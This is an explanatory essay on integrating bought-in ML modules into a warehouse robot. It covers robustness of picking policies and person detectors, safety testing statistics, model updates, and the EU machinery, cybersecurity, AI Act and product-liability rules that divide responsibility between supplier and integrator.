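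To find the cause, the researchers made the old gripper look like the new one, and the new gripper look like the old one. The unfamiliar look alone made two policies fail almost completely: X-VLA succeeded 0 times in 100 and π0.5 succeeded twice. Another policy, GR00T N1.7, still succeeded 72 times with the new look but only 29 times with the new mechanics. Replacing the arm while keeping the old gripper did less harm. The four policies with a wrist camera lost at most 19% of their successes, although OpenVLA fell from 96 successes to 37.

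Some policies largely avoid such losses. *Cloak* (2026) describes a policy whose visual input excludes its own gripper. With an unfamiliar robot hand, the policy's score fell only from 88.0 to 81.8, while that of a version of π0.5 fell from 89.3 to 54.4. The policy in *Supply Geometry, Learn Execution* (2026) uses the positions of objects relative to the gripper and succeeded in 80.2% of attempts on five unfamiliar simulated arms. In *VLMs are Native Action Models* (2026), average success fell only from 63.9% to 62.2% when a different arm replaced the one in the training data. B's policy may therefore transfer well, but C needs to see results from more than one robot before believing this.

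The problem also occurs on real robots. *LAP* (Zha, Hancock and colleagues, 2026) tested several published policies on three robots that were absent from their training data, with 20 attempts per task, and all of them scored zero. The paper's own policy, which learned movements as phrases such as "move left 5 cm", averaged just over 50%. In *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026), π0.5 controlled a physical robot that reached the right object in 70% to 80% of pick-up attempts but never grasped it. For C, this would be worse than a policy that did nothing, because the arm would still be moving among goods and people.

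Simulation therefore seems useful for identifying what may go wrong but unreliable for estimating how often. Even its rankings of policies should be treated with caution. Ide and colleagues found that scores from simulations with moved objects matched the rankings of policies on real robots no better than the standard scores did.

### Person detectors behind a different camera

*Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (Taiwo and Ekechi, 2026) tested a widely used detector on footage of pedestrians from raised cameras. The detector found 43% of the people in one scene, 26% in another, and 9% in a few frames from a third camera that looked almost straight down. It was trained on a general collection of photographs, which probably shows few people from above. C could run into the same problem if it mounted A's camera on a mast to see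 over pallets.

Even an exact calibration may not be enough. Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Benchmark*, moved a published vehicle detector to a car with five cameras and supplied the correct calibration for each, but the detector scored 0.041 on a scale from 0 to 1. It still associated rows of the image with distances that were right only for the original cameras. Its memory of earlier images also covered too short a time, because the new cameras recorded more images per second. When the researchers converted the images to match the original cameras and corrected both effects, the score rose to 0.420 without retraining.

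Camera height also matters to a detector that estimates distance from where an object meets the ground. *CHARM3R* (2025) tested detectors 0.76 metres above the car-camera height at which they were trained, and one mostly placed objects too close. A camera mounted too low can cause the more dangerous error of placing objects too far away. If the network is designed for a camera height of 1.2 metres and C mounts the camera at 1.0, a person 4 metres away appears to be at 4 × 1.2 / 1.0 = 4.8 metres.

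### How small errors build up

Each command from B's policy affects the next camera images, so errors can build up. If the policy moves the arm 1 cm too far left, it computes the next command from a slightly shifted view of the shelf. If B's training recordings contain few views from that position, the next command will probably be worse.

A simple model shows how quickly this can grow. Suppose the policy goes wrong with probability ε at each command and never recovers. An error at the first of *T* commands spoils all *T* of them, an error at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. For small ε, the expected number of bad commands is therefore about

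ε × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = ε × *T*(*T* + 1)/2

With an error rate of ε = 0.001 per command and 100 commands per pick, a pick would contain about five bad commands. If each error spoiled only one command, there would be 0.1 on average. The model is pessimistic, since real policies often recover from errors, but it explains why a policy can do very well on recorded images and badly on a robot.

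Poor calibration can start such a drift. Suppose the coordinate system of C's arm is rotated by 15 degrees relative to the one in B's laboratory. If B's policy gives commands relative to the gripper's current position, each command points 15 degrees in the wrong direction, and an uncorrected movement of 20 cm ends about 5 cm from its goal. In Hwang and colleagues' simulation of this error, π0.5 succeeded in only 25 of 120 attempts when it carried out 50 commands before using new images, and in 83 when it carried out 10. X-VLA, which gives absolute target positions, still succeeded in 114. Six short test movements were enough to measure the rotation and correct the commands, which raised π0.5 to 110 successes even with 50 commands at a time. C could make the same movements on its own arm in a few minutes.

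### Better scores and more collisions

A module's score can improve while the machine becomes more dangerous. Zhu and colleagues gave a published driving planner further conventional training, and its score for individual planned paths rose from 0.70 to 0.81. But when it drove in a simulation that responded to its actions, its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%.

The score covered each planned path as a whole, but the car follows only the start of a path before it plans again. A path that began slightly too fast lost hardly any points, but the car repeated the extra speed with every new plan. When the researchers trained the planner on the results of this replanning and on the speeds of human drivers, 95.2% of its drives succeeded, compared with 82.2% for the original planner.

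A detection score doesn't show which people the detector misses. Suppose one detector misses 1% of people, all of them within two metres of the robot, and another misses 3%, all of them more than ten metres away. C's robot would be safer with the second detector, although its score is worse.

Accuracy figures can also leave out the people the system fails to detect, who matter most for safety. Taiwo and Ekechi's best method placed people with a typical error of 0.59 metres in one scene, but it gave estimates for only 40% of the recorded positions. They then added simulated robots that were supposed to stop whenever someone came within half a metre. In 57% of the cases where someone was that close, the system did not trigger a stop, mostly because it had not detected the person.

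With the same detector, a different stopping rule that considered only the person's sideways distance, and ignored how far away they were, reduced the missed cases to 39%. But it also kept the robot standing unnecessarily 21% of the time instead of 1%. C therefore has to judge A's detector together with the rule that turns its output into a stop, by counting how often its own robot fails to stop for someone who is too close.

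### Testing the whole robot

C first checks the suppliers' assumptions by measurement. It measures the light in the darkest aisle and the camera's height with the robot fully loaded, and has colleagues stand at known distances. It also runs A's test images through the robot's video compression and C's converted version of A's network, then counts the people whom the original network detects but the converted version misses. C must also make sure it runs B's policy with the settings B tested. Hwang and colleagues got 97.75% from π0.5 with its documented settings, but 91.25% with the settings stored in the file they downloaded.

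Next, C measures the delay from the moment a person becomes visible to the moment the wheels stop. For example, a screen in front of a dummy drops and switches on a lamp, while a high-speed camera films the lamp and the wheels. C repeats this many times on a hot computer while B's policy works out difficult grasps. The longest delay measured may still not be the longest possible, so C can program the safety controller to stop the robot whenever the latest result is more than, say, 0.4 seconds old. C then uses 0.4 seconds plus the robot's stopping time in its distance calculation.

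C uses dummies for the hardest conditions, because a robot that failed to stop could hit a person. C dresses them in the warehouse's work clothes and places them kneeling, lying on the floor, leaning into shelves and half hidden by pallets. C should also combine difficulties, such as poor light and a half-hidden person. Fei and colleagues found that pairs of changes harmed a policy more than the results for each change alone suggested. A network may detect a plastic dummy more or less easily than a real person, so C repeats some of the poses with people while the motors are off.

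C then causes faults on purpose, after writing down what the robot should do in response to each one and how quickly. It unplugs the camera, smears the lens, freezes the image, tilts the mount by a degree and overloads the processor. It must also choose carefully where to insert a fault. When Cui and colleagues falsified the arm position that a policy received, the policy's success rate did not fall, apparently because it relied on its cameras. But a 2 cm error in the position that the arm's controller used cut success from 96% to 47%.

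Finally, C runs the complete robot for whole shifts, at first with nobody nearby. C could then discover that B's policy lifts the arm in front of A's camera, or that old commands are still queued after a stop. Somebody has to set up difficult situations, because ordinary operation produces too few of them. *SEAR* (2026) describes a physical robot that reset its own scene between practice runs. The robot did better in practice than in the final test, because its resets rarely produced the difficult starting positions that a human operator set up for the test.

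### What 300 trials can show

Suppose C runs 300 independent approaches at a customer's site and A's detector misses nobody. By the zero-failure rule, C can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate there is below 3/300, or 1%. At 20 encounters an hour, a 1% miss rate would mean a miss every five hours on average, so this result cannot justify relying on the detector for the protective stop.

The trials are good at revealing serious installation mistakes. If a badly mounted camera made the detector miss one person in 20, the chance of no misses in 300 trials would be 0.95³⁰⁰, or about one in five million. But the trials can't confirm the 0.1% miss rate on A's data sheet, because a detector with three times that rate would still get through all 300 without a miss 41% of the time. If A's figure were right for the site, two or more misses would occur in only about 4% of such tests, so C should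 look for a cause if it sees two.

C can add its 300 trials to the 3,000 that A completed without a miss, and claim a miss rate below 3/3,300, or 0.09%, only if the site is equivalent to A's test conditions. C is still trying to find out whether it is. C could be more cautious and give each of A's trials a tenth of the weight of its own, which would bring the total to 600 trials and the bound to 0.5%. However, there is no formula for choosing the weight, and C would have to defend its choice to anyone who questioned the result.

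C gets more out of its trials if it concentrates them where A has no data. Suppose 95% of the approaches at a site resemble A's tests, and the other 5% involve people in padded cold-store suits, which A never tested. If C uses all 300 trials for padded suits and the detector misses nobody, the bound for the whole site is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 1% ≈ 0.15%

Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of being wrong, so C can have at least 90% confidence in the combined figure. If C had tested people in the proportions in which they occur, only about 15 trials would have involved a padded suit, and the bound for workers in padded suits alone would have been about 18%.

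### The technical file and the signature

The results go into C's technical file. European Union law sets the file's minimum contents in Annex IV, Part A, and the table lists the entries that matter most for bought-in modules.

| Entry | What C's file contains |
|---|---|
| (g) Test reports | Site measurements, delay and fault tests, and the 300 trials |
| (j) Declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions | The documents for any partly completed machinery, such as a bare arm |
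| (k) Declarations of conformity of built-in products | A's declaration, if the detector is a safety component, and the one for the laser scanner |
| (m) Source code or programming logic of safety-related software | C's program for zones and speeds, and A's software if safety depends on it |
| (n) Description of sensor-based safety systems | What the systems can and cannot do, and how their makers developed and tested them |
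| (o) Research and tests on components | Evidence on whether the parts can be assembled and put into service safely |

B's policy probably comes without a declaration, so C can put B's documents with its own descriptions and test reports.

C needs entry (n) even if only the laser scanner can stop the robot, because the scanner is a sensor too. The entry becomes difficult to write if C relies on A's detector, because C would have to describe data and development processes that only A knows. A notified body's certificate identifies the product and any conditions of its approval but does not supply this information, and the body may release its evaluation report only if A agrees. C should at least read the conditions and check that its robot meets them.

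C signs the declaration of conformity for the whole robot, but this does not mean C promises that the detector will never miss anyone. Under Article 8, the robot has to meet the essential requirements when it is properly installed and maintained, and used as intended or under conditions that C could reasonably foresee. C could probably foresee a customer sending the robot down an unlit aisle.

C draws up one declaration for each model, not for each warehouse, and must ensure that every robot it produces matches the file. Tests at one customer's site provide little evidence of how the robot will perform with the lighting and clothing at another. If safety depends on such conditions, C must include checks for them in the instructions for use, and someone must carry out those checks before the robot starts work.

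### How aviation separates the part from its installation

The US Federal Aviation Administration can approve an article such as a satellite navigation receiver against a minimum performance standard, called a technical standard order. This approval covers the receiver's design and production, but installing it in an aircraft requires a separate approval. The installer must show that conditions in that aircraft, such as temperature and vibration, are within the range for which the maker qualified the receiver. The installer must also find a suitable place for the antenna and check that the aircraft's own radios do not interfere with reception. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has a similar system.

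A notified body's certificate for A's detector corresponds to the approval of the receiver, but C's robot usually needs no equivalent of the approval of the installation. If A has sold its detector as a certified safety component, C can on its own assess the rest of the robot, including the camera's position and the rule that turns detections into stops. The experiments with changed cameras suggest that this is a weak point, because a detector that passed every test on A's mount could miss many people when it is on C's mount.

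Machinery authorities could not easily copy the aviation system, because thousands of integrators build machines in small numbers, often for a single site. An outside examiner with a few days at the site would learn no more from 300 trials than C does. But the examiner could check fairly cheaply whether C had measured the conditions in A's documents, and whether the robot stops when someone unplugs the camera. Today, a warehouse that wants such a check has to ask for it when it orders the robot.

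## Updating the module after the machine is in service

Firm A keeps improving its person detector after Firm C delivers its first robots. A new version puts C's evidence in doubt, because that evidence comes from tests of the old one. Suppose A sells the detector as a certified safety component, and C relies on it near the shelves to stop the arm when it spots people the laser scanner cannot detect. A customer complains that the detector misses people carrying large boxes, so A trains a new model.

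### From the supplier's new model to the robot

A decides when the new model is good enough to offer. It repeats its tests and tells the notified body about the change. Under a type-examination, the body must approve any change that may affect conformity before the certificate covers it. A then updates its declaration of conformity and sends C the model with a description of the changes.

C decides whether its robots will use the model. It repeats every test whose result depends on the network, including detection from its own camera position and the delay when the computer is busy. If C sells more robots with the new model, it must update its technical file and keep its declaration current.

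A robot already working in a warehouse needs a new declaration for the whole machine only if the update is a substantial modification. But the warehouse company, as an employer, must still ensure that its equipment is safe for its workers. *Transformation of machinery* (van der Heijden and van Leeuwen, 2024), a guideline from the Dutch industry federation FME, advises the employer to keep a "modification file". The file should describe the old and new states, assess the risks, explain why the change is not substantial and include test reports for all safety-related functions. A warehouse company can hardly assess the risks of a neural network whose internal workings it cannot examine, so C should send most of this file with the update.

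| Step | Who decides | Who tests | Who signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A releases the new model | A | A | A, after the notified body approves the change |
| C builds the model into new robots | C | C | C |
| The model goes into a robot already in use | C and the warehouse company | C, with a check at the site | Nobody, unless the modification is substantial |

### What counts as a substantial modification

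European Union law defines the term in Article 3(16) of the Machinery Regulation. All of these conditions have to be met:

1. Someone changes a machine or a related product, such as a safety component, by physical or digital means after its sale or first use.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan the change.
3. The change affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk.
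4. The machine or product therefore needs a guard or protective device that requires a change to the safety control system, or additional measures for its stability or mechanical strength.

Under Article 18, whoever makes such a modification legally becomes the manufacturer. They must carry out a new conformity assessment, with a notified body where Annex I requires one, and sign their own declaration.

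An update that C has planned is not a substantial modification. According to recital 32, the original risk assessment should address software updates that the manufacturer foresees. C could state in its technical file that the detector will receive retrained models, and specify which properties will stay the same and which tests each model must pass. The sentence "the software will receive updates" would probably not be enough, because a manufacturer could then exempt almost any later change by predicting it vaguely.

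The position is more complicated if A sends the model straight to the robots over the internet without asking C. A is the detector's manufacturer and planned the change, so the detector has not undergone a substantial modification. But C, the robot's manufacturer, did not plan the change. If the new model takes 0.3 seconds longer to detect people, and the robot therefore needs a light curtain connected to its safety controller, the robot has undergone a substantial modification. A, which may never have seen the robot, then becomes its legal manufacturer.

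If a warehouse employee pressed "install", it is unclear whether A or the warehouse company carried out the modification. Repeated upgrades make this harder to determine. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* points out that several modifiers may each be responsible for their own part, and that separating their responsibilities can be difficult.

### An update that only makes detection worse

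Suppose A's unplanned update raises the miss rate from one person in 1,000 to three in 1,000. The risk has increased, but the obvious remedies are to reinstall the old model, train a better one or slow the arm down. None of these is a guard, a protective device or a measure for stability or strength, so the update seems to fall outside the wording of the definition in Article 3(16).

Recital 26 is a little broader, since it refers to "new significant protective measures", which could include a lower speed limit. But a recital cannot replace the narrower conditions in the article itself. A better argument for including the update is that a robot with a poor detector needs another protective device, such as a 3D sensor, for as long as the poor model stays installed. This argument works if detection has become so bad that C would have to add a sensor, but not if the decline is small, even if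 it affects a thousand robots at once.

Van der Heijden and van Leeuwen avoid the problem by leaving out the last condition. In their decision tree, any unplanned change that creates a hazard or increases a risk is substantial. In one example, someone alters a wrapping machine to take 60 kg rolls of foil instead of 20 kg rolls. They call this substantial because lifting the rolls could injure workers, although they mention no new guard or stability problem. By this reasoning, the worse detector would count as a substantial modification. This is a prudent rule for a firm to follow, but it goes further than the Regulation.

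Distributors face a stricter rule than other firms. Under Article 17, a distributor that modifies a product already on the market is treated as its manufacturer if compliance "might be affected". A distributor that installs the worse model before reselling a robot could therefore take on all of C's duties, while a warehouse company that installs the same model might take on none.

The worse model is still subject to some controls. According to van der Heijden and van Leeuwen, changed software that includes a safety function needs its own conformity assessment and declaration, even if the machine is not substantially modified. This requirement fits A's model well, because A sells it separately. It fits less well for a detector that C trained for its own robot, since nobody sells that detector separately. C could also argue that it had planned any update it carries out itself.

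The AI Act's broader definition covers unplanned changes that affect compliance with its own requirements, including accuracy, but it no longer applies directly to machinery. The Commission may add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation only by amending Annex III (see *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). It could use this power to require detectors to remain accurate throughout their lives, but not to change the Regulation's definition in Article 3.

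### Records of versions and decisions

Several rules in Annex III matter for updates. Section 1.2.1 bans hazardous changes to settings or rules, including changes that an operator makes. C therefore has to prevent a technician from raising the detection threshold when the robot stops too often. The rule seems to have been written for changes made on site, and it fits poorly with a model that A trained in its own offices.

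Under section 1.1.9, the robot has to identify the installed software that it needs to operate safely, and show this information at any time in an easily accessible form. It also has to collect evidence of any intervention in the software or change to its configuration, legitimate or not. For A's detector, C should record the model file, the numerical precision and the settings, because "version 2" could mean the original network on one robot and a converted copy with a different threshold on another.

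The control system must also log interventions and every version of safety software uploaded after the sale. The log has to cover five years from each upload. If C updates the detector every three months, the log will eventually contain about 20 versions. But the Regulation doesn't expressly require anyone to keep the old models, and it defines "source code" as the currently installed version. If A deletes its old models, an investigator may learn which one was running during an accident but be unable to test it.

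The Regulation does not specify which data on safety-related decisions the manufacturer must keep for a year for control systems with self-evolving behaviour. Video at 5 megabits per second would take 2.25 gigabytes an hour, or 9 terabytes a year for a robot that works 4,000 hours a year. The detector's outputs alone need far less space, but they do not show whether a person was in view when the detector reported nobody. A reasonable compromise is to record all outputs and keep the images from shortly before and after each stop, including stops the scanner triggered.

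Both sets of data are kept "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity when an authority gives reasons for requesting them. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), which gives the trade union view, describes a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a colleague of the driver. The driver has no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The Regulation may require such a record to exist, but it gives the driver no right to see it. C should also keep a separate set of data for improving the robot, since the word "exclusively" may prevent it from using the compulsory logs for this.

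Of these rules, the Commission's guide so far explains only section 1.1.9 and the five-year log, according to IBF Solutions.

### When a security update changes a certified model

A certificate is easiest to maintain if nobody changes the software, but from 11 December 2027 the Cyber Resilience Act (European Union, 2024) will require A to update it. The EU adopted the Act partly because users received too few security updates, and at irregular intervals. The Act applies to most products with software and a data connection. Their manufacturers must deal with security weaknesses throughout a support period, normally at least five years, and supply security updates without delay and generally free of charge.

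Suppose someone finds a weakness in the software library that A's detector uses to decode camera images, and an attacker could use it to take control of the module. A has to supply a corrected library, but the new one rounds some pixel values differently. A person whose score was just above the detection threshold may now score below it, as can happen when C converts the network to 8-bit numbers, even though A has not changed the network. The corrected library may also slow the detector and so lengthen the safe distance. C can either leave a known weakness in its robots or install software that differs from the version A tested and the notified body approved.

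The Act eases the conflict by requiring manufacturers to supply security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible. A can replace only the library, leave the network's parameters unchanged, and run its stored test images through both versions. If every output is identical, the earlier detection results probably still apply, and C mainly has to measure the delay again. If some outputs differ, A has to treat the corrected version as a new model. In the meantime, C can disconnect the robots from the internet or slow their arms.

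The Cyber Resilience Act defines "substantial modification" differently, based on cybersecurity and the product's intended purpose. Prighter's *Recital 42* reproduces the Act's explanation that maintenance does not necessarily count as a substantial modification if the product's purpose, functions and level of risk stay the same, but that a manufacturer's upgrade may affect compliance. A has to check each update against both laws.

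Machinery makers asked for the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements to start on the same day as the Act, almost eleven months later than planned. They estimated that compliance costs more than one million euros per platform architecture, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that the dangers of remote access had been known for years. The July amendment did not include the delay. For the technical work, IBF Solutions points to the standard EN 50742, which describes one way to protect safety functions from interference through software, data and connections.

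### Fewer errors overall, but new ones

Suppose A tests both models on the same 10,000 cases, each with one person in view. The old model misses 100 people and the new one misses 80, but the old model detected 30 of those 80. The new model therefore detects 50 of the people the old model missed and still misses the other 50.

| | New model detects the person | New model misses the person |
|---|---|---|
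| Old model detects the person | 9,870 | 30 |
| Old model misses the person | 50 | 50 |

The improvement is probably real. If the models were equally good and the cases were independent, each of the 80 cases in which the models differ would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 50 to 30 would occur only about 3% of the time.

But the update can make some sites more dangerous. Suppose 400 of the test cases show kneeling people, and the old model misses 10 of them while the new one misses 32. The miss rate for kneeling people rises from 2.5% to 8%. In the other 9,600 cases, misses fall from 90 to 48. In a warehouse where 30% of the people near the robot are kneeling to fill low shelves, the overall miss rate would rise from 1.4% to about 2.8%. The new model is worse wherever more than about 7% of the people near the robot are kneeling.

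New errors can also be more dangerous than old ones because C and the workers have adapted to the old ones. C may have added a sensor where it knew that the detector was weak, and the workers may have learned to keep away from the robot when carrying boxes. But nobody has taken precautions for kneeling people, because the robot used to detect them. In *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed that when people decide when to trust a program's advice, an update that makes the program more accurate can still make the team's decisions worse if the program now fails where people have learned to trust it.

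Yan, Xiong and colleagues call such new errors "negative flips" in *Positive-Congruent Training* (2021). They reduced these flips in image classifiers by training the new model to imitate the old one, with more weight on the images that the old one had classified correctly. Combining several networks reduced the flips further. Bansal and colleagues similarly penalized new errors during training. Such a penalty can reduce overall accuracy because it limits how much the new model can change.

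C could also run both models and stop the arm if either detects a person. In A's test, this would have missed only the 50 people whom both models missed. But the arm would also stop whenever either model gave a false alarm. Running both models also takes about twice the computing power, which could delay the results.

No test of this size can rule out new errors. Even if the new model had detected all 9,900 people the old one detected, the zero-failure rule would still allow it to miss up to 0.03% of the people the old one would detect. At 20 encounters an hour, that could mean one new miss every 165 hours.

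### Agreeing on updates in advance

C's first precaution is to pin the version, so that its robots accept only the exact model, libraries and settings that C has tested. Before starting, the robot calculates a cryptographic fingerprint of the files, a number that changes if anyone alters them, and compares it with the approved one. The contract should also forbid A from sending updates directly to the robots. Pinning makes more work for A, which must keep supplying security updates for old versions while C tests new ones.

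The two firms can then agree on a plan for changes. It might let A retrain the network with more images but not change the camera, the output format or the maximum delay. It should limit how much the miss rate may rise for each group of people as well as overall. If the limit for each group is half a percentage point, A's new model fails because of its results for kneeling people, even though its overall miss rate is better. The plan should also say how much notice A gives, which tests each firm repeats and who pays for them.

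The US Food and Drug Administration can approve a plan for future changes together with a medical device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The Machinery Regulation has no such procedure, but a detailed plan in C's technical file would help show that C foresaw the update.

Much of the retesting can run automatically. Van der Zwaan (2026), an executive at the software company Solid Sands, recommends systems that start tests whenever someone changes the development tools or the configuration, and that link the results to each software version. This helps keep a safety case up to date and reveals differences that need further analysis. Automatic retesting works well for tests on stored images, but Firm B's picking policy also needs new trials on a robot.

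C should release the new model in stages. At first, the old model keeps control of the robot while the new one processes the same images. If the robot's computer is too slow to run both, C can process the recorded images overnight. Ten robots that each work 80 hours, with 20 encounters an hour, would produce 16,000 encounters. At the rates in A's test, the models would disagree on 128 of these, few enough for somebody to check by hand. The check would not find people whom both models missed. C can then give the new model control of a few robots at one site before updating the others.

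Each robot should install the update only while it is standing still and nobody is working on it. It should keep the old version so that C can restore it if problems appear, and C should practise doing so before the release. Restoring an old version can also bring back a security weakness, so C must be able to restore the old network while keeping later security fixes. Because many systems block all older software to stop attackers from reinstalling a version with a known weakness, C also needs a way to authorise the old network.

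Finally, C has to tell A about failures in the field. A useful report includes the images, the module's exact version and settings, the camera's position and the conditions at the time, with workers' identities removed where possible. If the module fails to detect a person in a padded suit, C may think it was an accident, but A may have had the same report from three other integrators. The contract should also require A to warn all its customers when it finds a dangerous weakness, including those still using an older version.

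## Dividing information and liability between supplier and integrator

The Machinery Regulation gives an integrator very little right to information, so Firm C needs a contract to be sure that Firm A will tell it about dangerous weaknesses in the detector. Most of what Firm A knows about the detector is in A's technical file, which A has to show only to the authorities and, if one is involved, its notified body.

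### Who can see the supplier's file

Under European Union machinery law, what C receives, and what an authority can demand from the supplier, depend on the module's legal category.

| Module | What the integrator receives | What an authority can demand from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Safety component | Declaration of conformity and instructions for use | Everything needed to show compliance, including source code if necessary |
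| Partly completed machinery | Declaration of incorporation and assembly instructions | The same |
| Ordinary component | Nothing | Nothing under the Machinery Regulation |

An authority that obtains the file has no duty to share it with C. An authority investigating C's robot can ask C for evidence about Firm B's picking policy, but the Regulation gives it no way to get that evidence from B.

The notified body that certified A's detector also keeps a copy of the file. The Commission and the member states can ask for one, but other notified bodies can obtain only the certificate and its additions. If C has to take its robot to a different notified body, that body has no right to see A's test results either.

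C may never hear about failures of the detector. Where necessary, the manufacturer of a safety component keeps a register of complaints and tells its distributors about this monitoring. C builds the detector into a robot instead of reselling it, so it is not a distributor. A dealer could therefore learn of a problem before C does.

### What the integrator needs, and why suppliers hold back

The table lists the information C needs beyond the compulsory documents, with the objections A is likely to raise.

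| Information | What C does with it | Why A may refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Trials and misses for each posture, distance, light level and type of clothing | Decides where it needs its own tests | Competitors could advertise against A's worst figures |
| Known failures, including those other integrators reported | Adds a sensor or restricts the robot's use | Other customers' secrets, and fear of lawsuits |
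| Where the training data came from and whom they show | Looks for conditions that the data do not cover | The data were expensive, and the images show identifiable workers |
| Notice of changes before a release | Plans its tests | The notice reveals A's plans and weaknesses it has not yet fixed |

A has good reasons to keep its training images and methods secret, but these reasons hardly apply to error counts. A competitor that learns that A's detector missed 32 of 400 kneeling people still doesn't know how to build a better one, and the figures identify nobody. The strongest objection in practice is probably commercial, because an honest supplier that provides a detailed table can lose a sale to one that provides a single flattering average. C can reduce this risk by asking every bidder for the same table before it chooses.

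Sometimes the supplier cannot answer the integrator's question because it started from a network that another firm had trained. The integrator should ask the supplier to say so in writing, so that it knows it needs to run more tests of its own.

### Article 25(4) of the AI Act

Article 25(4) of the AI Act would help C. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system and any firm that supplies a part of it to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) explains that the Act's rules on cooperation cover the suppliers of inputs as well as the firms responsible for the high-risk system.

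The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) strengthened this article in July by adding AI models to the parts that Article 25(4) covers and making breaches punishable by fines. It also expanded Article 25(2), which applies when one firm turns another firm's AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. These duties are close to C's list, but a provider can avoid them by clearly stating that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

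None of this helps C with its detector, because the same amendment took machinery out of the AI Act's direct rules. Article 25 does not apply to systems that are high-risk because of their role in machinery. Only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 still apply to them, with some provisions on regulatory sandboxes to follow.

Article 25 of the AI Act is also unlikely to return through Annex III of the Machinery Regulation. In that annex, the Commission must reflect Section 2 of the AI Act's Chapter III and four other articles (17, 19, 72 and 73), but Article 25 is in Section 3 and is not one of the four. The Commission must also ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, which could support including Article 25, but it may only add health and safety requirements. These concern the design and construction of products, so a duty to sign an agreement with another firm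 hardly qualifies.

The additions may still give C some leverage. If C buys an unfinished arm with a detector inside and must itself meet the new requirements on training data and documentation, it can tell suppliers that it cannot legally use a detector without their records.

Article 25(4) can also apply if C's robot evaluates how well individual warehouse workers perform, because that function may be high-risk under the AI Act's separate list of uses, which includes employment. The rules for those uses apply from 2 December 2027, and the move of machinery does not affect them.

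The Commission planned to develop guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain during 2026, according to MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025). C might be able to use some of their wording in its contracts, even where the article itself does not apply.

### The new Product Liability Directive

A different law, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), determines who pays if the robot injures somebody. Also called the Product Liability Directive ((EU) 2024/2853), it makes manufacturers compensate people for harm from defective products, even if the manufacturers were not at fault.

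The new liability directive covers products that a firm places on the market or puts into service after 8 December 2026. The first printing gave 9 December, which would have left products sold that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date in May. Member states must have their national laws in force by 9 December, according to the text published on the legal website Lexaris. A robot that C first sells just before Christmas will therefore fall under the new liability rules but the old machinery rules.

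The Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and treats its developer as a manufacturer. B probably has no duties under machinery law for its picking policy, but B can be liable for a defect in that policy, like any other component maker.

C is liable for the whole robot, including defects in the modules it built in. A is also liable if a defect in its detector made the robot defective. The injured person can demand full compensation from either firm, and no contract between A and C can limit that right.

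People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to their property, but not for damage to property used only for professional purposes. If the robot crushes a worker's foot and knocks over a shelf, the worker can claim for the injury, but the warehouse company cannot use these rules to claim for the shelf. C cannot use them to recover the value of a robot that A's detector has ruined. Both firms would have to claim under a contract or other national law.

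A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the product's purpose is to prevent harm, the court also considers any failure to prevent it. It is far from clear whether a single miss makes A's detector defective. The test is what the public at large can expect, and under recital 31 warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so A's argument that its data sheet promised 99.9%, not 100%, may not succeed. A court might find the robot defective because C relied on such a detector, without finding the detector itself defective.

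The European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026) warns that defectiveness and causation can be hard to prove. Causation is especially hard to prove where software only prompts a person to make a harmful decision. This could matter for a camera that alerts a driver, but much less for a detector that stops a robot arm directly.

### Evidence and presumptions in court

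The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But once that person has shown that the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The defendant may have to compile new documents from its records. The court can protect trade secrets by redacting documents or limiting who attends a hearing.

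An injured worker may therefore obtain test results that A was free to withhold from C when C signed the declaration of conformity. The worker would probably have to sue A as well as C, because a defendant has to disclose only the evidence it holds. The Product Liability Directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law.

The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
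- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

It also presumes a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that what they cannot prove is likely. Recital 48 gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and adds that the claimant need not explain how the AI system works. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions.

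Missing logs can count as a breach of a safety requirement. If C did not keep the five-year log of software versions, it would have difficulty explaining the accident and could also face a presumption of defect.

These rules give A less reason to hide known failures. A's liability does not depend on whether it knew about the defect. A can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time, but member states may restrict this defence. If A does not share its list of failures with C, a court may still see it.

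### A weakness that neither firm knew about

Suppose a worker is kneeling with their back to the camera, filling a low shelf, when the robot's arm injures them. C relies on A's detector to stop the arm there. A states in its documents that the detector covers kneeling adults, but nearly all the kneeling people in A's data faced the camera, and the detector misses most people who kneel facing away. The court sets the damages at €300,000.

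The detector falls short of what A promised, and both it and the robot are probably defective. The worker can collect the whole sum from C, which can then try to recover it from A under national law. C has a strong claim because it kept to A's conditions. A would struggle to argue that nobody could have discovered the weakness, since a few tests with a colleague facing away from the camera would have revealed it. A might reply that C should also have found it.

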